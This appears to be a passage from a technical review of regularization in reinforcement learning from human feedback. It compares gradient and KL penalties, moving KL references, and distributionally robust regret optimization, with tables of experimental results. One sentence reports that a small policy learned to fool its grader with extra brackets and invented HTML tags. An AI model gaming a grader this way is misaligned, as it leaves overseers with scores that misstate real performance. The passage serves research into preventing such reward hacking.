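A reward model is probably wrong where its score changes abruptly between very similar responses, because the true reward should change more gradually. Suppose 20% of the response pairs a policy generates are near-copies whose true rewards differ by at most 1 but whose reward-model scores differ by more than 3. By Ackermann and colleagues' bound, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss is then at least 0.02 above the lowest possible. A policy that settles where the gradient stays small avoids many such pairs.

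To estimate the penalty's effect, the program takes a small trial step, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so this added about 1% to the total time.

A policy with only two possible responses shows how this penalty differs from the KL penalty. The policy starts by writing the higher-scoring response 1% of the time, and β and γ are both 1. The table shows how often the policy writes that response once training converges.

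| Lead in score | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.9% | nearly 100% |
| 10 points | 99.6% | 2.7% |

The KL penalty restrains the policy when a response scores modestly higher, but a very high score outweighs the penalty. The gradient penalty does the opposite, because a large lead makes the objective steep and the policy stalls before it reaches the high-scoring response. This helps if the 10-point lead is a mistake, but if the response really is that good, the policy misses it. The gradient penalty also slows training, because policy gradient methods learn faster when the objective is steep.

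Ackermann and colleagues compared the two penalties on general instructions, tuning each method separately. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table shows win rates against reference answers for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
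| KL penalty with moving reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty's advantage was larger when a small language model graded mathematics answers. Without a penalty, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a similar run, a smaller policy learned to fool the grader with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

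They also reported the reward model's accuracy alongside the policy's win rate for three complete repeats of the 1.5B experiment. The gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, moving the KL reference worked slightly better. In the summarization task, they measured the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's current responses. After each move of the reference, the gradient rose and then shrank, and the loss fell as the gradient shrank. The reward model hadn't changed, so its loss fell only because the policy had moved to responses that it scored more accurately.

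This supports their explanation for why moving the reference helps. If each round reached the exact optimum, moving the reference i times would have the same effect as dividing β by i. But no fixed value of β did as well in their test, so the path training took must have mattered.

The mathematical argument assumes a policy with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe a language model. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty doesn't protect against a broad region of responses that the reward model consistently overrates, because the objective is flat there even though it is wrong.

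### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO) applies the idea of regret to the policy's objective. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the reward model's errors on a prompt, added up over all responses, come to at most δ. It then looks for the policy with the smallest regret under the worst errors of that size:

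worst-case regret = δ + max over y of [ r(y) − δ × π(y) ] − average score

Older robust methods maximize the worst-case reward instead. Suppose the polite email scores 2.0, the rude one scores 1.0, and δ is 2.

| Polite email written | Worst-case regret | Worst-case average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A policy that minimizes regret chooses the polite email 75% of the time. Maximizing the worst-case reward instead gives an even split, ignoring the scores. The paper proves that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, DRRO's policy has at least as high a true reward as the older robust method's. But in that case, maximizing the reward model's score would do at least as well as DRRO, so the theorem supports DRRO only over the older robust method.

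A KL penalty with β = 0.91 would also produce 75% if the starting policy wrote both emails equally often. If the starting policy wrote the polite email 1% of the time, the same penalty would produce only 3%, while DRRO's target would still be 75%. But increasing δ moves DRRO's ideal policy toward an even split over all possible responses, most of which are gibberish for a language model, so δ must be chosen carefully.

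In practice, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely generates. It has no KL penalty, but it increases δ as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grows. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a reward model that agreed with the ground-truth model on 85.7% of pairs. The peak gain in true reward, averaged over five runs, was 1.43 with DRRO, 1.27 with GRPO, 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with the older robust method.

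The experiment has two limitations. None of the methods compared is described as using an ordinary KL penalty, so the results don't show that DRRO works better than using such a penalty. DRRO also used the ground-truth model to set its initial δ and choose other settings, though never to update the policy. Two methods that use ensembles of reward models peaked at 0.94 and 1.00, below plain GRPO, whereas Coste and colleagues had found such ensembles helpful. Comparing peaks may understate the value of ensembles, since their main benefit is preventing the decline after the peak.

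### The optimizer as part of the baseline

None of these experiments compares a loss designed for policy quality with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same preference pairs. Nikulkov's comparison uses equal data but a different kind of loss. R-Align rewards a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts, but it also gives the judge extra information from a stronger model.

Moving the KL reference raised Pythia-1B's win rate by 8 points in one study and 16 in another, with no new labels and no change to the reward model. A new reward-model loss could easily appear to produce a similar gain if its developers also changed the KL reference, the length of training or the way they normalized rewards. Tuning the optimizer separately for each reward model would make a comparison of the two losses fairer and show how well each works with a good optimizer, which is what developers need to know.
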